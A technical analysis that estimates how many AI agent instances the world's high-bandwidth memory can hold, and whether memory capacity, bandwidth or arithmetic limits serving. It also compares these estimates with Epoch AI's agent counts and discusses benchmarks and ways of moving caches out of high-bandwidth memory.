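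Operators still have reasons to keep more copies than they need. Spreading a model over many racks slows each user's output. If one copy serves 22,000 instances, a failure in any of its racks can stop all 22,000. Companies also want copies in different regions, and competitors won't share theirs.

The number of weight sets falls only for the largest models. Suppose in 2028 operators give 10% of their memory to large models, 60% to middle ones and 30% to small ones, and half of each share holds weights. They would have about 3,000 large weight sets, 170,000 middle ones and 2.3 million small ones. Small models would account for 93% of the weight sets but only 30% of the memory, so a worldwide count of weight sets mostly measures how many small models are running.

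The table may overstate the growth in instances because it assumes that caches stay at 5 GB. Under Nesov's rule, the cache per token grows with the square root of a model's active parameters, which he projects will rise twentyfold between 2026 and 2030. The cache for the same context would then be about 4.5 times as large, or 22 GB. Memory for inference grows only 5.3-fold over those years, so the number of instances would rise from 320 million to about 380 million, instead of 1.7 billion. Recent models need less cache than the rule predicts because their developers kept compressing it. The number of instances can multiply only if this compression continues and longer contexts don't cancel out the savings.

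### Which inputs matter most

The table below varies one input at a time from the middle case for 2028, which has 910 million instances and 280,000 weight sets. Memory stays evenly split between weights and caches, except in the row that changes the batch size.

| Input | Range | Instances | Weight sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache per instance | 40 to 0.1 GB | 110 million to 46 billion | 280,000 |
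| Instances per weight set | 100 to 10,000 | 55 million to 1.4 billion | 550,000 to 140,000 |
| Share of memory used for inference | 40 to 80% | 610 million to 1.2 billion | 190,000 to 380,000 |
| Total HBM made by the end of 2028 | 16.1 to 24.5 EB | 740 million to 1.1 billion | 230,000 to 350,000 |
| Memory for one weight set | 140 to 0.6 TB | 910 million | 33,000 to 7.6 million |

Cache size has by far the largest effect on the number of instances, a factor of 400. Part of that comes from context length, since an ordinary cache for a million tokens is 125 times as large as one for 8,000. Model design can matter more, since a Llama-type cache takes about 370 times as much memory as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's at the same context length. Sharing has a smaller effect, a factor of about 3.5 in the most favourable coding example.

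The number of instances depends least on memory production, which differs by a factor of only 1.5 between the low and high cases. Production is also the best-documented input, whereas leading developers don't publish their cache sizes. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already compress their caches as far as DeepSeek does, the middle estimate could be 50 times too low. Any that don't could start with their next models, much sooner than memory makers could build new factories.

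In the last row, model size doesn't affect the number of instances, but only because the even split lets the batch grow with the model. Model size matters a great deal if something other than memory limits the batch. Suppose operators can't serve more than 1,000 instances per weight set at an acceptable speed. The 2028 memory would then hold 1.6 billion instances of a model that needs 0.6 TB, but only 63 million of one that needs 140 TB, because each instance's share of the memory would have to include a thousandth of the weights.

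### Epoch AI's count of agents

Epoch AI published its own estimate on October 2, 2026, in Jason Li's report *How many AI agents could run on the AI chips shipped through 2027?* The abstract on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page gives a range of 33 to 171 million agents running frontier models at once, or billions running efficient open models.

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many AI agents the world's HBM could run. It starts from HBM because memory limits how many AI chips the world can build. It first calculates how many Nvidia GB300 GPUs could be built if all the HBM projected to ship from 2025 through 2027 went into them, then multiplies that number by how many agents one GB300 can run. Li and Bye define an agent as a single session that runs continuously on a model of the class that powers coding tools such as Claude Code.

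The number of agents per GPU depends heavily on the model. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, compares five models on the same hardware. The lowest result is 30 to 60 million agents, for Claude Fable 5, and the highest is 1.9 billion, for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters.

For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the estimate uses serving benchmarks, which measure how many agents real hardware can run. Nobody outside Anthropic can run such a test on Fable 5's weights, so the estimate presumably relies on another input listed in the abstract, the cost of an hour of agent work. If an hour of an agent costs twice as much as an hour of a GPU, the agent probably uses about two GPUs. Prices include profit, so this method would overestimate the hardware each agent uses, and count too few agents, unless it corrects for the developer's margin. If half the price in this example is profit,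 the agent uses about one GPU.

The count also assumes that:

- every chip is running, although Li and Bye note that data centre construction and other constraints could delay some of them;
- all of the computing goes to agents, with none set aside for training or other uses;
- enough people want the agents' work, which Li and Bye consider the main uncertainty.

Li and Bye assume a lower share in a separate revenue estimate, with 20% of the computing serving paying customers. At that share, the same hardware would run 7 to 34 million frontier agents for customers.

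### How many agents one GPU can run

AgentPerf, a published benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, fits Epoch AI's figure for DeepSeek well. Nvidia describes it as replaying recorded sessions of coding agents that alternate between reasoning and using tools. The test adds agents until the system can no longer meet a set level of service. Artificial Analysis defines three levels for DeepSeek V4 Pro: 20 tokens per second with 95% of responses starting within 10 seconds, 60 tokens per second with 95% starting within 5 seconds, and 180 tokens per second with 95% starting within 3 seconds. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, the measurements cover only periods in which all the agents have been active for at least 30 seconds, which excludes the easier start of a test.

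Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 57.5 agents per GPU for the GB300 and 1.4 for the older H200. If Epoch AI used the GB300 figure, its 1.9 billion agents would need about 33 million GPUs with 9.5 EB of HBM. The central estimates of HBM output for 2025 through 2027 add up to 11.4 EB. Allowing for some memory that never reaches a working chip, the two totals are close enough that Epoch AI probably used this benchmark or one with similar results.

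The counting formula explains part of the gap between the two chips. DeepSeek V4 Pro's weights need about 960 GB, including the usual allowance for extras. A standard H200 server has eight GPUs and 1,128 GB of HBM in total, so one set of weights leaves 21 GB per GPU for caches. In a GB300 rack, one set leaves 274 GB per GPU, 13 times as much. AgentPerf found a 41-fold difference in agents per GPU, so speed probably accounts for the remaining factor of three.

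Results like these depend on the test workload. SemiAnalysis spent more than $3 million on a dataset of coding-agent traffic for its own benchmark. Its earlier scenarios used single requests with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. These are very different from the traffic of an agent, which returns to the same long context many times and sometimes starts a burst of sub-agents.

### Why the two estimates differ

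The middle case in the yearly table has 580 million instances at the end of 2027, 3 to 18 times as many as Epoch AI's range for frontier models. Comparing the memory behind each estimate shows where the difference comes from. The figures for Epoch AI assume that the hardware in its estimate has 9.5 EB of HBM, as the AgentPerf result implies.

| Estimate for 2027 | Memory | Memory per agent, including weights | Agents |
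|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly table, 5 GB caches | 5.8 EB | 10 GB | 580 million |
| Epoch AI, frontier models | 9.5 EB | 56 to 290 GB | 33 to 171 million |
| Yearly table, 0.1 GB caches | 5.8 EB | 0.2 GB | 29 billion |
| Epoch AI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.5 EB | 5 GB | 1.9 billion |

Epoch AI starts with more memory because it assigns every chip to agents, while the yearly table reserves 40% for training and research and deducts some more for losses and delays. With the table's 5.8 EB, Epoch AI's method would give only 20 to 104 million frontier agents, because it assumes 6 to 29 times as much memory per agent as the table does.

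Large caches and weights could explain some of this, but probably not all. Claude Fable 5 has the highest figure, 160 to 320 GB per agent. If its weights take up 2.4 TB, the middle estimate for a 2026 model, and each agent has a 5 GB cache, that figure implies only 8 to 16 agents sharing each set of weights. Anthropic is unlikely to run such small batches with so many users, since each extra agent on the same weights lowers the cost per agent. Larger weights and caches would allow somewhat bigger batches, but a simpler explanation is that each agent uses so much of a GPU's computing time that the GPU runs out of time before its memory is full. A high profit margin in the price would also raise the estimate.

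The DeepSeek figure supports the explanation based on speed. At 57.5 agents per GPU, a GB300 rack runs about 4,100 agents and has 4.8 GB of memory for each after loading the weights. DeepSeek V4 Pro needs about 2% as much cache as a common form of grouped-query attention. If that form resembles Llama's, a context of 128,000 tokens takes about 0.8 GB, and the rack could hold more than 23,000 such agents. Some of the benchmark's sessions may be longer, and servers keep old caches for reuse, but the rack's memory could hold almost six times as many agents as it ran, which suggests that speed limited the number of agents before memory did.

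Epoch AI's figures are therefore closer to the number of agents that can work at the same time, while the yearly table gives the number that memory can hold. A waiting agent takes up memory but uses hardly any of the chip's time, so if most agents spend most of their time waiting, the number in memory could be several times the number producing tokens at any moment.

Epoch AI's conversion into GB300s adds some uncertainty because it treats every gigabyte of HBM as equally useful. In AgentPerf, an H200 has 100 GB of memory for each agent it can run, compared with 5 GB for a GB300. Efficiency differs even between neighbouring generations. SemiAnalysis measured up to 2.83 times the throughput for DeepSeek V4 Pro on GB300 racks as on GB200 racks, with only 1.5 times the memory. The effect on the total is limited, because the memory made in 2025 that did not go into GB300 racks is about 15% of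 the three years' output. Newer chips may also run more agents per gigabyte than the GB300, which would raise the count.

The ratio of agents to memory has been changing quickly. Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* bases its figure on an index of how well chips run agents and on chip sales data. In the central estimate, memory for inference only doubles between the end of 2025 and the end of 2026. The periods don't match exactly, but if both figures are roughly right, each gigabyte of HBM came to support more than twice as much agent work within about a year.

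## Whether memory capacity, memory bandwidth or arithmetic runs out first

Three things limit how many instances a rack can run: its memory capacity, how fast its chips can read that memory, and how fast they can do arithmetic. Engineers usually compare only the two speeds. Zhao and Liu (2026), in *Heterogeneous Computing*, argue that this misses a common situation with AI agents, in which full memory keeps a chip from using much of either speed.

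For a rack with one weight set of size *W* and *B* instances that each have a cache of size *K*, the limits are:

*capacity: W + B × K ≤ memory*

*bandwidth: (W + B × K) / reading speed ≤ time per pass*

*arithmetic: B × operations per instance / arithmetic speed ≤ time per pass*

A pass is one run through the model for the whole batch. The operations include prefill for any new input that arrives in the meantime. The time allowed for each pass depends on how fast the instances have to run. At 35 tokens a second and one token per pass, the limit is 29 milliseconds.

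A rack whose memory is full has to evict a user's cache, as *Service-Induced Congestion in Memory-Constrained LLM Serving* points out. A rack that is short of bandwidth or arithmetic can still run all its instances, but more slowly, so the number it can run depends on the slowest speed users will accept. Epoch AI sets that minimum at 35 tokens per second, about what GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 delivered through their developers' services in May 2026.

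### Epoch AI's model of one rack

Epoch AI's May 2026 model estimates how long a GB200 rack takes to serve a batch of *B* requests to K2.6, each with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. The rack is rated to read memory at 576 TB per second and to perform 720 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second. Because chips can read and calculate at the same time, the estimate counts only the slower of the two.

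| Stage | Arithmetic | Moving data to and from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill, 8,000 tokens | 1 × *B* ms | 0.9 + 0.0005 × *B* ms |
| Decode, 1,000 tokens | 0.3 × *B* ms | 868 + 0.5 × *B* ms |

Arithmetic limits prefill, and bandwidth limits decode at every batch size. Reading the weights a thousand times takes 868 milliseconds, and all instances share those reads. Reading one instance's cache a thousand times takes 0.5 milliseconds.

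Epoch AI describes the 0.3 milliseconds as the time for each decoding step, but it appears to be the time for all 1,000 steps. K2.6 has 32 billion active parameters, and each needs one multiplication and one addition per token. Those 64 billion operations take 0.09 microseconds at the rated speed. Attention adds roughly twice that time at this context length, for a total of about 0.3 microseconds per token, or 0.3 milliseconds per thousand tokens. If a single step took 0.3 milliseconds per instance, arithmetic would limit decoding at batch sizes of three or more, which contradicts Epoch AI's charts.

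Prefill leaves bandwidth idle and decode leaves arithmetic idle, so servers run them together. While a batch decodes, the rack processes the next requests' input in pieces, a technique called chunked prefill. The time for a full cycle is then the larger of total arithmetic and total reading:

*time = max(1.5 × B, 869 + 0.5 × B) milliseconds*

Reading memory and doing the arithmetic take equal time at a batch size of about 870. Below that, each added instance raises the rack's total output, because more instances share each reading of the weights. Above it, adding instances slows every instance down and leaves total output unchanged. Epoch AI's calculation uses 0.5 milliseconds for decode arithmetic instead of the 0.3 it derived earlier. With 0.3, the crossover is at about 1,090.

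Longer inputs lower the crossover sharply, to 130 instances at 25,000 tokens. During prefill, each token attends to all the tokens before it, so attention arithmetic grows with the square of the input length, while the cache grows linearly.

For short requests, the crossover comes long before memory is full. The weights and 870 caches take up about 740 GB, less than 6% of the rack's HBM. Although 870 is the most efficient batch size, the rack can run many more instances. At the rated speeds, each of the 870 would receive about 770 tokens per second, so an operator could add thousands more before the speed per instance fell to 35 tokens per second.

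### Speculative decoding and measured speeds

Speculative decoding, in which the main model checks a draft model's guesses, can yield several tokens for one reading of the weights and caches. Epoch AI estimates that the best current versions triple decoding output at a given batch size. They don't speed up prefill, so total output rises by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

Speculative decoding uses extra arithmetic to check guessed tokens, and some of that arithmetic is wasted on wrong guesses. It therefore helps only while memory bandwidth is the limit, and it lowers the batch size at which arithmetic becomes the limit.

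Epoch AI based its correction for real-world speeds on 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5, which seems to have the same design as K2.6. The runs come from InferenceX, which SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* describes as a public benchmark that tests models on real hardware. Fitting the correction to these runs gave an arithmetic efficiency of 65%, along with the 30% bandwidth efficiency and the 5-millisecond delay per pass. Before the correction, the speed model overestimated speeds by a factor of five on average, though by less in the runs with the highest output.

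The 30% mostly reflects delays that the model leaves out, such as communication between chips, rather than a property of the memory. Sessions with long contexts can also delay the others in their batch. In a GB300 test described in *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), this added 9.8 milliseconds to each step of a mixed batch, 8.4 of them in attention. Even the largest runs in the fit used far fewer chips than a full rack, so the 30% may not hold at that scale.

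With the measured efficiencies, the formula puts the crossover at about 12,000 instances without speculative decoding, and at about 1,300 if the main model checks four tokens per pass and keeps three. The popular figure of 870 assumes ideal hardware, so it doesn't describe real GB200 racks.

The estimate of total output is steadier. For 8,000-token inputs, Epoch AI's correction reduces a GB200 rack's output from 640,000 tokens per second to 400,000. That is enough for about 11,400 instances at 35 tokens per second each, while the rack's memory could hold 46,000, so arithmetic runs out first for this kind of request.

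### When memory fills before bandwidth runs out

The capacity and bandwidth formulas both contain *W + B × K*, the total data in memory. With ordinary attention, each pass reads all of it. Bandwidth therefore runs out before capacity if the rack can't read a full memory in the time available for one pass. Context length doesn't affect this, because 13 TB takes just as long to read whether it holds a few long caches or many short ones.

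The time needed to read all of a rack's HBM is its capacity divided by its bandwidth. If speculative decoding yields three tokens per pass, each pass can take up to 86 milliseconds at 35 tokens per second.

| Rack | Time to read all HBM at rated speed | Time at 30% of rated speed | Highest speed per instance at which memory still fills first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 23 ms | 78 ms | 36 tokens/s |
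| GB300 | 36 ms | 120 ms | 24 tokens/s |
| Rubin | 13 ms | 43 ms | 62 tokens/s |

The last column includes the 5-millisecond delay. At 35 tokens per second, memory capacity runs out first on GB200 and Rubin racks, and bandwidth runs out first on GB300 racks. The GB300 has 50% more memory than the GB200 but can't read it any faster. In 86 milliseconds, either rack can read about 13.9 TB, enough for K2.6's weights and about 3,000 instances with contexts of 128,000 tokens. A GB200 rack has room for 2,900 such instances and a GB300 rack has room for 4,500, so about a third of the GB300 rack's memory would be useless for instances that are all generating tokens at that speed.

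On the GB200, memory capacity runs out only slightly before bandwidth. If real bandwidth were below 29% of the rated figure, bandwidth would run out first. On the GB300, real bandwidth would have to reach about 45% of the rated figure for memory to fill first. Leaving 15% of memory free, as servers often do, cuts the reading time on a GB200 to 66 milliseconds and makes capacity a somewhat clearer limit there.

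Without speculative decoding, bandwidth is the limit on all three racks. Each pass must then finish within 29 milliseconds, but even the Rubin rack takes 43 milliseconds to read its whole memory at the measured efficiency. With long contexts, a GB200 rack would run about 790 instances, barely a quarter of the number that fit in its memory.

Demand for faster output has the same effect. At 100 tokens per second with speculative decoding, a GB200 rack could run only about 850 of these instances. Generating tokens faster for each user reduces total output. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describe a test in which going from 25 to 260 tokens per second for each user cut output per GPU from about 5,900 tokens per second to 200.

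At the very highest speeds, the main limit is the time spent starting and synchronizing thousands of small programs on the chip for each token, rather than memory capacity, memory bandwidth or arithmetic. With a single user, GLM-5 reads about 21 GB of active weights per token at 4 bits, so eight B200 chips, with a combined bandwidth of 64 TB per second, could in theory produce about 3,000 tokens per second. The fastest result SemiAnalysis lists for conventional software was 181 tokens per second, on a GB300 rack with 8,000 input tokens. Most of the gap comes from this overhead. TileRT, which combines the small programs into one, reached 340 tokens per second on eight B200s, but each server could handle only one request at a time.

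### New prompts and cached ones

The table compares the number of instances that the 48,000 GB200 and GB300 racks could run with the number that fit in their memory. The first number comes from dividing Epoch AI's estimates of world output, which treat every prompt as new, by 35 tokens per second.

| Input tokens per request | Output of all racks, tokens per second | Instances at 35 tokens/s | Instances that fit in memory |
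|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million | 2.8 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 170 million | 880 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million | 170 million |

Memory could hold five times as many instances as the racks can run at the two shorter lengths, and twelve times as many at the longest. Reading 128,000 new tokens to write 1,000 is mostly prefill, so arithmetic is clearly the limit. This workload fits a service that summarizes long documents and reads each one only once.

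Coding agents mostly resend text that the server has already processed. Quilici and colleagues built SemiAnalysis' dataset of agent traffic from more than 8,000 of their coworkers' sessions with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In the 393 sessions they published, the median call had 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens. According to SemiAnalysis, a perfect cache could supply 99.2% of a typical call's input. That leaves about 1,100 new tokens, or two to three for each output token, instead of 128.

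Epoch AI's formulas give a rough estimate of the arithmetic such an agent needs. At 128,000 tokens of context, K2.6 needs about 3 microseconds of a GB200 rack's rated arithmetic per output token. That is ten times as much as at 8,500 tokens, because attention covers more text. At 65% efficiency it becomes about 5 microseconds, so checking four tokens per pass takes about 20 microseconds. New input adds 9 to 15 microseconds per pass, assuming 2.5 to 4 new input tokens per output token. A rack with 86 milliseconds per pass could then run 2,500 to 3,000 agents.

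That is almost the same as the capacity limit of 2,900 and the bandwidth limit of 3,000. The three limits are close partly by luck, and errors in the efficiency figures could easily change their order. In practice the rack would run fewer agents than any of the limits allows, because chunked prefill doesn't overlap attention perfectly with other work. Because the limits are so close, adding only one of the three resources to a GB200 rack would do little for this workload.

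Arithmetic becomes the limit again if the server often fails to find an agent's context in its cache. Suppose it has to recompute a tenth of the context, or 12,800 tokens, at each call. The arithmetic per call would rise more than fourfold, and the rack could run only about 650 agents. When a server running the model MiniMax M3 divided its cache into four separate parts, sessions often landed on a part that didn't hold their history. The server found only 29% of the input in its cache, although 96% was reusable.

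Too little memory also causes cache misses, which make the chips recompute results they could have stored. A shortage of capacity can therefore look like a shortage of arithmetic. An operator who watches only how busy the chips are might buy faster ones when the system needs more memory or better routing.

### Agents that wait for tools

A waiting agent takes up memory but uses no bandwidth or arithmetic, so the more time agents spend waiting, the more likely memory capacity is to run out first.

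In the sessions Quilici and colleagues published, the median wait between calls was 3.84 seconds, shorter than the 13 seconds it takes to write 444 tokens at 35 per second. But about a tenth of the waits were longer than a minute, probably because the agent needed an answer from a person. The waits roughly follow a log-normal distribution, and one that fits both the median and the share of waits over a minute has a mean of about 38 seconds, ten times the median. The same reasoning gives a mean output of about 1,000 tokens, which takes 29 seconds to write. With these means, the average agent is active 43% of the time.

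Bandwidth that supports 3,000 active instances would support about 7,000 such agents. That is more than even a GB300 rack can hold, so memory capacity would run out first on all three kinds of rack. If the server evicts caches after a minute of waiting, agents with caches in memory are active about two-thirds of the time, and a GB300 rack would run out of capacity and bandwidth at nearly the same number of agents.

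Main agents also wait for sub-agents. About 44% of the sessions used at least one sub-agent, and the median sub-agent ran for more than two minutes. The main agent usually stayed idle until a group of sub-agents had finished, and its long context took up memory during the wait if the server kept it. Faster output increases the share of time spent waiting. At 125 tokens per second, writing 1,000 tokens takes 8 seconds, so with the same waits an agent would be active for only 17% of the time.

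### Attention that reads only part of the cache

The bandwidth formula assumes that each pass reads every cache in full, so it does not hold for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which use sparse attention and read only part of each cache. At 8-bit precision, GLM-5.2 needs 6.1 GB to store a context of 128,000 tokens. On each pass it reads all of the index keys (0.34 GB) but the full entries of only 2,048 tokens (0.09 GB), which in total is about 7% of what it stores.

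A GB200 rack could hold about 2,100 of these instances. Reading the weights and other data they need for one pass would take about 8 milliseconds at 30% of rated bandwidth. Capacity is by far the tighter limit, since bandwidth would allow every instance to run at more than 200 tokens per second even with the memory full.

LMSYS's *HiSparse* (2026) describes sparse attention as often limited by memory capacity rather than arithmetic. On eight H200 chips running GLM-5.1 with 32,000 input tokens, output stopped rising early as the number of requests grew, because the caches had filled the GPU memory. Software that kept only the active parts of the caches in GPU memory more than tripled output at 256 simultaneous requests. The chips had the same bandwidth and arithmetic speed in both cases, so a lack of memory capacity must have been limiting output. With few requests, the software made the server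 slightly slower.

vLLM's *GLM 5.3 Optimizations, Part 1* (2026) reports a similar gain on a test with coding agents. It also explains why the method doesn't work for ordinary attention, which needs every token of a running session in GPU memory. For models that do use sparse attention, operators can relieve the capacity limit without buying more HBM, at the cost of traffic to slower memory.

### What limits real servers

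The GB200 and GB300 are a natural comparison because they have the same memory bandwidth, but the GB300 has 1.5 times the memory and 1.5 times the 4-bit arithmetic speed. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 744B* reports that, on coding-agent sessions at 125 tokens per second for each user, the GB300 rack processed 52,305 tokens per second per GPU and the GB200 rack processed 24,804. These totals probably include input reused from the cache.

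If bandwidth had been the limit, the two should have performed about equally. Faster arithmetic alone could explain a 1.5-fold difference in performance, but the actual difference was 2.1-fold. Extra memory can improve performance more than proportionally because the weights take up the same space on both, especially when each copy of the model runs on only part of a rack. Differences in settings may also have contributed. Among eight-chip servers, which lack the rack's fast links, the B300 beat the B200 by only 17%, despite having 50% more memory.

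Quilici and colleagues describe those two servers running DeepSeek V4 Pro in more detail. The B300 handled 384 sessions at once, and its HBM held about 43 million tokens of cache, just short of what the sessions needed. Of the input looked up in the cache, 91% was in HBM. The B200 handled 196 sessions and held 22 million tokens, but only 73% of the input was in HBM, and nearly another 20% came from ordinary memory. With 50% more memory, the B300 handled roughly twice as many sessions, as the capacity formula predicts when weights take up a large part of each server's memory.

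The B300's figures also suggest that DeepSeek's caches are larger in practice than its published compression implies. After the weights were loaded, the server had 1.1 to 1.3 TB left for 43 million tokens, or 26 to 31 KB per token. The published compression implies about 6.5 KB, if the baseline for that compression resembles Llama's attention. Serving software may account for much of the difference, because it must manage several kinds of cache for this model and may keep parts it will never use again. One program for storing caches outside HBM cut the space it needed per token almost twentyfold by saving only the useful parts.

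With caches of that size, 48 sessions would nearly fill a GPU's memory. That is not far below the 57.5 agents that the GB300 ran on AgentPerf, so full memory may help explain that result, which had seemed to be limited by speed. If so, better software could raise the number of agents without any change to the chips.

### Which workloads meet which limit

The table gives the number of instances a GB200 rack could support under each limit, at 35 tokens per second unless stated otherwise. All but the last row use Kimi K2.6, and every row assumes speculative decoding.

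| Workload | Capacity | Bandwidth | Arithmetic | Runs out first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat with a new 8,000-token prompt | 46,000 | 48,000 | 11,000 | Arithmetic |
| New 128,000-token document | 2,900 | 3,000 | 300 | Arithmetic |
| Coding agent, always active, 128,000 tokens in cache | 2,900 | 3,000 | 2,500–3,000 | Nearly a tie |
| The same agent at 100 tokens/s | 2,900 | 850 | 850–1,000 | Bandwidth, narrowly |
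| The same agent, active 43% of the time | 2,900 | 7,000 | 5,800–7,000 | Capacity |
| GLM-5.2 agent with sparse attention | 2,100 | 31,000 | Not estimated | Capacity |

Smaller caches make arithmetic more likely to run out first. If K2.6 could store the same context in a tenth of the space, the rack's memory and bandwidth could each support about 29,000 agents. Its arithmetic would still support only about 3,000, unless the new design also reduced the arithmetic needed for attention. This is why counts based on a 0.1 GB cache, which run into the tens of billions, probably far exceed the number of agents that could work at once.

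### How fast each limit is rising

Memory bandwidth has grown faster than arithmetic capacity. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI memory bandwidth was growing by a factor of 4.1 a year (range 4.0 to 4.5) and its arithmetic capacity by a factor of 3.4. It calculated bandwidth by multiplying each chip's sales by its rated bandwidth, and put the total for the five largest chip designers at 68 to 75 million TB per second.

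Epoch AI projected that output for a model of fixed size would grow by a factor of 3.4 a year, whatever the context length, because the slower-growing resource limits output in the long run. Demand was growing much faster, by a factor of about 10 a year according to two rough measures, the tokens Google processes and an estimate for all providers.

The projection left out memory capacity, which seems to be growing more slowly than bandwidth or arithmetic. In the central estimate, the total HBM made since 2023 grew 2.4-fold in 2025 and about twofold in 2026. The periods don't quite match, but the gap in growth is large enough to suggest that chips can read each gigabyte more often than before, which makes capacity a tighter limit relative to bandwidth. Rubin continues the trend, taking about a third as long as the GB300 to read its whole memory. If Nvidia switches from 12-die to 8-die stacks,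 each stack will hold a third less, and the reading time will fall further unless bandwidth also drops.

Working chips held roughly 2.6 EB of HBM at the end of 2025. Dividing that by their total bandwidth gives an average of 35 to 38 milliseconds to read all of a chip's HBM once, close to the GB300's time. That would make bandwidth the more common limit for active agents on the chips of 2025. The memory estimate may be somewhat high, though, since an H200 takes only 29 milliseconds.

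Epoch AI has since developed the Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. It used this index to derive the 4.6-fold yearly growth in agent capacity that it reported in November 2026. Arithmetic capacity at 8-bit precision grew only 2.6-fold a year, so each unit of it supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. If arithmetic were the only limit on agents, the two capacities should have grown at about the same rate, so memory and communication must matter a good deal to agents.

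The new figures also suggest that growth in computing power has slowed since May. The computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, while total computing power has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. A forecast for agents based only on computing power would now be too low, and one based only on memory would leave out the improvement in how much work each gigabyte supports.

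### Power and packaging

Electricity and chip packaging can limit the whole fleet, whichever resource runs out first inside a rack. Memory has been a tighter constraint than packaging since 2025.

Power may matter more. Quilici and colleagues describe it as a critical constraint for the leading AI companies, which find money easier to get than electricity. Based on AgentPerf results, NVIDIA says its GB300 racks run up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as its earlier Hopper chips. A company with spare GB300s but no spare power would gain by switching off working Hoppers to run them. The Hoppers' HBM would then hold no instances, so a power shortage could reduce the memory in use well before the chips wore out.

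## Keeping instances outside high-bandwidth memory

The counts so far assume that an instance's cache stays in HBM for as long as the instance exists. If servers instead move the caches of waiting agents elsewhere, HBM limits how many agents can run at once, but not how many can exist.

### What a server can do with a paused agent

A server can leave a paused agent's cache in HBM, copy it to ordinary memory or a solid-state disk, or delete it and recompute it later. *TripleKV* (2026) compares how three serving systems handle a simple case in which agent A is waiting for a tool when agent B arrives. Continuum leaves A's cache in HBM for the whole wait, so B can't use the space. vLLM evicts the cache and reloads it when A's next request arrives. A then waits for the copy, and other agents queue longer because the server has reserved HBM for A's cache. TokenCake also moves the cache out, but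 it predicts when the tool will finish and reloads the cache just beforehand. A resumes on time, though B may have to wait until A is done.

How long a reload takes depends on the link between the chip and the other memory. Take a Kimi K2.6 agent with 128,000 tokens of context and a 4.5 GB cache. Many servers connect chips to ordinary memory through PCIe, a standard link whose fifth generation carries 64 GB per second in each direction, according to Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EfficientAgent*. At that speed, the transfer takes

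*4.5 GB / 64 GB per second = 0.07 seconds*

Real transfers are slower. In *LoomKV* (Zhu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), loading a context of 110,000 tokens onto two Nvidia H800 chips took 117 to 141 milliseconds. If each chip loaded half, its link carried roughly 40 GB per second. At that rate, the 4.5 GB cache would take about 0.11 seconds to load. Solid-state disks typically deliver less than 5 GB per second, according to *PAM* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), so one disk would need at least 0.9 seconds. *PatchKV* (2026) points out that the server also has to find the saved blocks and rebuild their layout before the agent can continue.

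Recomputing the cache means running prefill on the whole context again. Wang and colleagues timed 32 Huawei processors on 96 requests to GLM-5.2, each with 128,000 tokens, of which 90% were already in a cache. The processors finished in 105 seconds, so they computed about 11,700 new tokens per second. Without a cache, one context would take

*128,000 tokens / 11,700 tokens per second = 11 seconds*

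A GB200 rack is much faster. Epoch AI's output estimates imply that the rack could recompute about ten K2.6 contexts of this length per second if all 72 chips did nothing else. Recomputing one context therefore takes about 7 seconds of one chip's time, whereas reloading it occupies a link for a tenth of a second and leaves the chip mostly free for other work.

| What happens to the 4.5 GB cache | Delay when the agent resumes | What it costs |
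|---|---|---|
| It stays in HBM | None | 4.5 GB of HBM during the wait |
| The server moves it to ordinary memory | About 0.1 seconds | 4.5 GB of ordinary memory |
| The server moves it to one solid-state disk | About 1 second | 4.5 GB of flash |
| The server deletes it | 0.1 seconds with a whole GB200 rack, longer with part of one | 7 chip-seconds of arithmetic |

Moving caches out of high-bandwidth memory doesn't always save time. Shao and colleagues ran coding agents on three kinds of GPU, with and without ordinary memory for caches. The extra memory shortened the runs by about 9% on Nvidia's RTX 3090 and by up to 40% on its H20, but every run on the H800 took 8 to 87% longer. The H800 has about seven times as much arithmetic speed for each byte its link to ordinary memory can carry, so recomputing a cache is relatively quick. However, the main test model had only 3.3 billion active parameters.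 K2.6 needs about 27 times as much arithmetic per byte of cache, even without counting attention, so reloading its caches should save time on fast chips too.

### Which caches to move

Many tool calls finish in a few hundred milliseconds, which is less time than it takes to move a long cache out of HBM and back. In *Idleness is Relative*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that 44 to 72% of waits in three collections of coding sessions lasted no more than two seconds, but that the longer waits accounted for 99% of all waiting time. If a server could tell which waits would be long, it could therefore get nearly all the benefit by moving caches only during those waits.

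An agent's recent behaviour is a fairly good guide to how long its next wait will be. Agents tend to make many short calls in a row, in busy phases with a median length of about 20 seconds. After a short wait, the next wait is also short 75 to 81% of the time. Xia and colleagues built a scheduler, MORI, that ranks agents by the share of recent time they spent waiting. It keeps the caches of the busiest agents in HBM and those of the next busiest in ordinary memory, and lets the server delete the rest. In tests on real hardware under heavy load, MORI raised output by an average of 64% over the best existing system that moved caches out of HBM.

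*Ask the Tool, Don't Guess* (2026) proposes a more direct method, in which the server estimates when the agent will return by reading the progress of the program it is waiting for. Most of the waiting comes from a few long jobs, such as software installations, builds and test suites, and these programs often track their own progress.

Agents in a large service can be idle for most of a session. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) analysed Microsoft's records of 17 million model calls from a research agent over eight days in June 2026. If the service had kept every session's cache from its first call to its last, the model would have been working for only 5.6% of that time. The caches of the 11,358 sessions live at the peak would have needed an estimated 502 TB with a Llama-type design. With K2.6's smaller cache, that works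 out to 54 TB, or 4.7 GB per session.

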